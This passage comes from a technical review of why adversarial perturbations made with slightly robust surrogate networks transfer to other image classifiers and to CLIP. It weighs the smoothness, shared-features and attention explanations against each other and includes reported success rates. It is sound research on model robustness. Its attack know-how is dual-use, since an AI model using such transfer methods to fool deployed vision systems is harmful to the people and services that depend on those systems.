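To test this, the researchers took 9,900 pairs of unrelated photographs and perturbed one photograph in each pair until the surrogate represented it much like the other. They then measured whether a target also represented the two alike, using the cosine between its representations in the layer before the final scores. For VGG-16, the average cosine was 0.33 with an ordinary surrogate, 0.53 with one that resisted perturbations of length 0.1, and 0.33 again with one that resisted length 5. For ViT, the corresponding figures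 were 0.07, 0.20 and 0.09. The cosine generally peaked at lengths of 0.1 to 0.5 for convolutional targets and at somewhat greater lengths for transformers, close to where the attacks on their labels worked best.

This is good evidence that perturbations made with slightly robust surrogates change other networks' representations in the intended way, but weaker evidence that the networks had similar representations to begin with. The attack follows the surrogate's gradients, so it could also transfer better because the surrogate's loss surface is smoother.

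Zhang and colleagues argue for smoothness in *Why Does Little Robustness Help?*, although they think it is only half the answer. Adversarial training minimises the highest loss within a distance ε of each image, which is the loss at the image plus the largest rise nearby. If the image is at a local minimum of the loss, its slope there is zero, and

largest rise ≈ ½ × greatest curvature × ε²

Adversarial training therefore penalises curvature, and the penalty grows with ε. In their experiments, curvature fell steeply with a little adversarial training and then levelled off, while gradient alignment with ordinary targets declined gradually throughout. Transfer would then improve while curvature was falling quickly and worsen once it had levelled off, because alignment would still be declining.

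Zhang and colleagues tested this on surrogates trained in many different ways. On ImageNette, gradient alignment had a correlation of 0.72 to 0.86 with the success rate, and smoothness had one of 0.41 to 0.63, depending on the target and the budget. Together the two accounted for 69 to 85% of the variation in success. On CIFAR-10, smoothness became more important as the budget grew. Against a DenseNet-121, its correlation with success rose from 0.42 at a budget of 4 to 0.70 at 16, while the correlation for alignment fell from 0.88 to 0.59. This makes sense because a longer step takes the perturbation farther from the point where the gradients were compared.

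Other training methods can also produce good surrogates. In attacks on VGG-16 on ImageNette with a perturbation budget of 8, adversarially trained surrogates succeeded 52% of the time, less often than those trained with either sharpness-aware minimisation or the penalty on sensitivity to pixels. That penalty also discourages a network from using fragile features, so its success is consistent with both the smoothness and shared-features explanations. Sharpness-aware minimisation distinguishes between them better because it acts on the weights and does not directly penalise sensitivity to pixels. But against MobileNetV2, surrogates trained with it succeeded only 42% of the time, compared with 59% for adversarially trained ones.

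Awad and colleagues propose a third explanation, that adversarially trained networks rely on more general parts of the image. They used integrated gradients, a method that estimates how much each pixel contributed to a network's output by adding up gradients as the image brightens from black. For a photograph of an ostrich, an ordinary DenseNet-121 relied on the texture of the feathers and patches of background, while the adversarially trained version relied on the head, body and legs. A perturbation that disrupts those parts might fool any network that uses them to recognise ostriches.

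The evidence for this reading is a handful of example images. The researchers did not measure whether two networks with similar maps were more likely to fool each other. Their attack also follows integrated gradients, so it may work better with surrogates whose maps highlight the object. The advantage might be smaller with another attack.

The three explanations are hard to separate because adversarial training changes features, smoothness and attention together. The best clue is that the ideal amount of robustness depends on the target. Increasing the length of the training perturbations from 0.1 to 1 lowered success against VGG-16 from 79% to 62% but raised it against CLIP from 11% to 27%. Both targets were attacked from the same surrogates, with the same loss surfaces and attention maps, so success must also depend on how the surrogate and target relate, such as how well their gradients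 align or which features they share.

To go further, researchers would need to measure curvature, gradient alignment, the similarity of representations on unperturbed images, and the overlap between attention maps on the same pairs of networks. CKA would suit the comparison of representations because it requires no attack. If representational similarity still predicted transfer among pairs with equal curvature and alignment, shared features would have an effect beyond geometry. If it did not, shared features could still be the reason the gradients align. Testing the attention explanation also requires an intervention, such as confining the perturbation to the object or to the background and checking whether adversarially trained surrogates lose their advantage when it can't alter the object.

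### Models trained with text

CLIP learned from captions, so it can classify a photograph by comparing it with a written description of each label, without training on the labels. Perturbations made with a more robust ResNet-50 got CLIP to give a chosen label 27% of the time, which shows that networks trained on text and networks trained on labels share at least some weaknesses. The ordinary ResNet-50's failure to do this could otherwise have meant that the two kinds of network have separate weaknesses.

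*X-Transfer* (2025) found that one universal perturbation can fool many CLIP encoders, which turn images into representations. Shared ImageNet labels can't explain this, since CLIP doesn't train on them. A strong shared texture bias is also a less likely cause than it is for ordinary ImageNet classifiers, because models trained with text tend to rely more on shape. But the encoders do share a training objective and may have trained on similar images. In the deepfake study, a similar shared training history was enough to raise transfer considerably.

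### Predictions and results

| Explanation | What it predicts | What the experiments found |
|---|---|---|
| Shared reliance on texture | Surrogates that use less texture should fool ordinary networks less often. | Adversarially trained surrogates fooled them more often in 27 of 32 pairs, though nobody measured these networks' use of texture. |
| Shared fragile features | Shared training data should help, and very robust surrogates should do worse on ordinary targets. | Shared data helped by 3 or 19 points, depending on the attack. Heavy adversarial training reduced targeted transfer to convolutional networks. The benefit of slight robustness needs a further assumption. |
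| Aligned gradients and smooth loss surfaces | Transfer should rise with both, and targets with small gradients should resist. | Both correlated with transfer on small sets of classes. Adversarially trained targets resisted ordinary surrogates but not adversarially trained ones. |
| Similar internal representations | A shared architecture or pretraining should help. | Both helped. Slightly robust surrogates also had the most effect on other networks' representations, but similarity alone cannot explain why transfer has a direction. |
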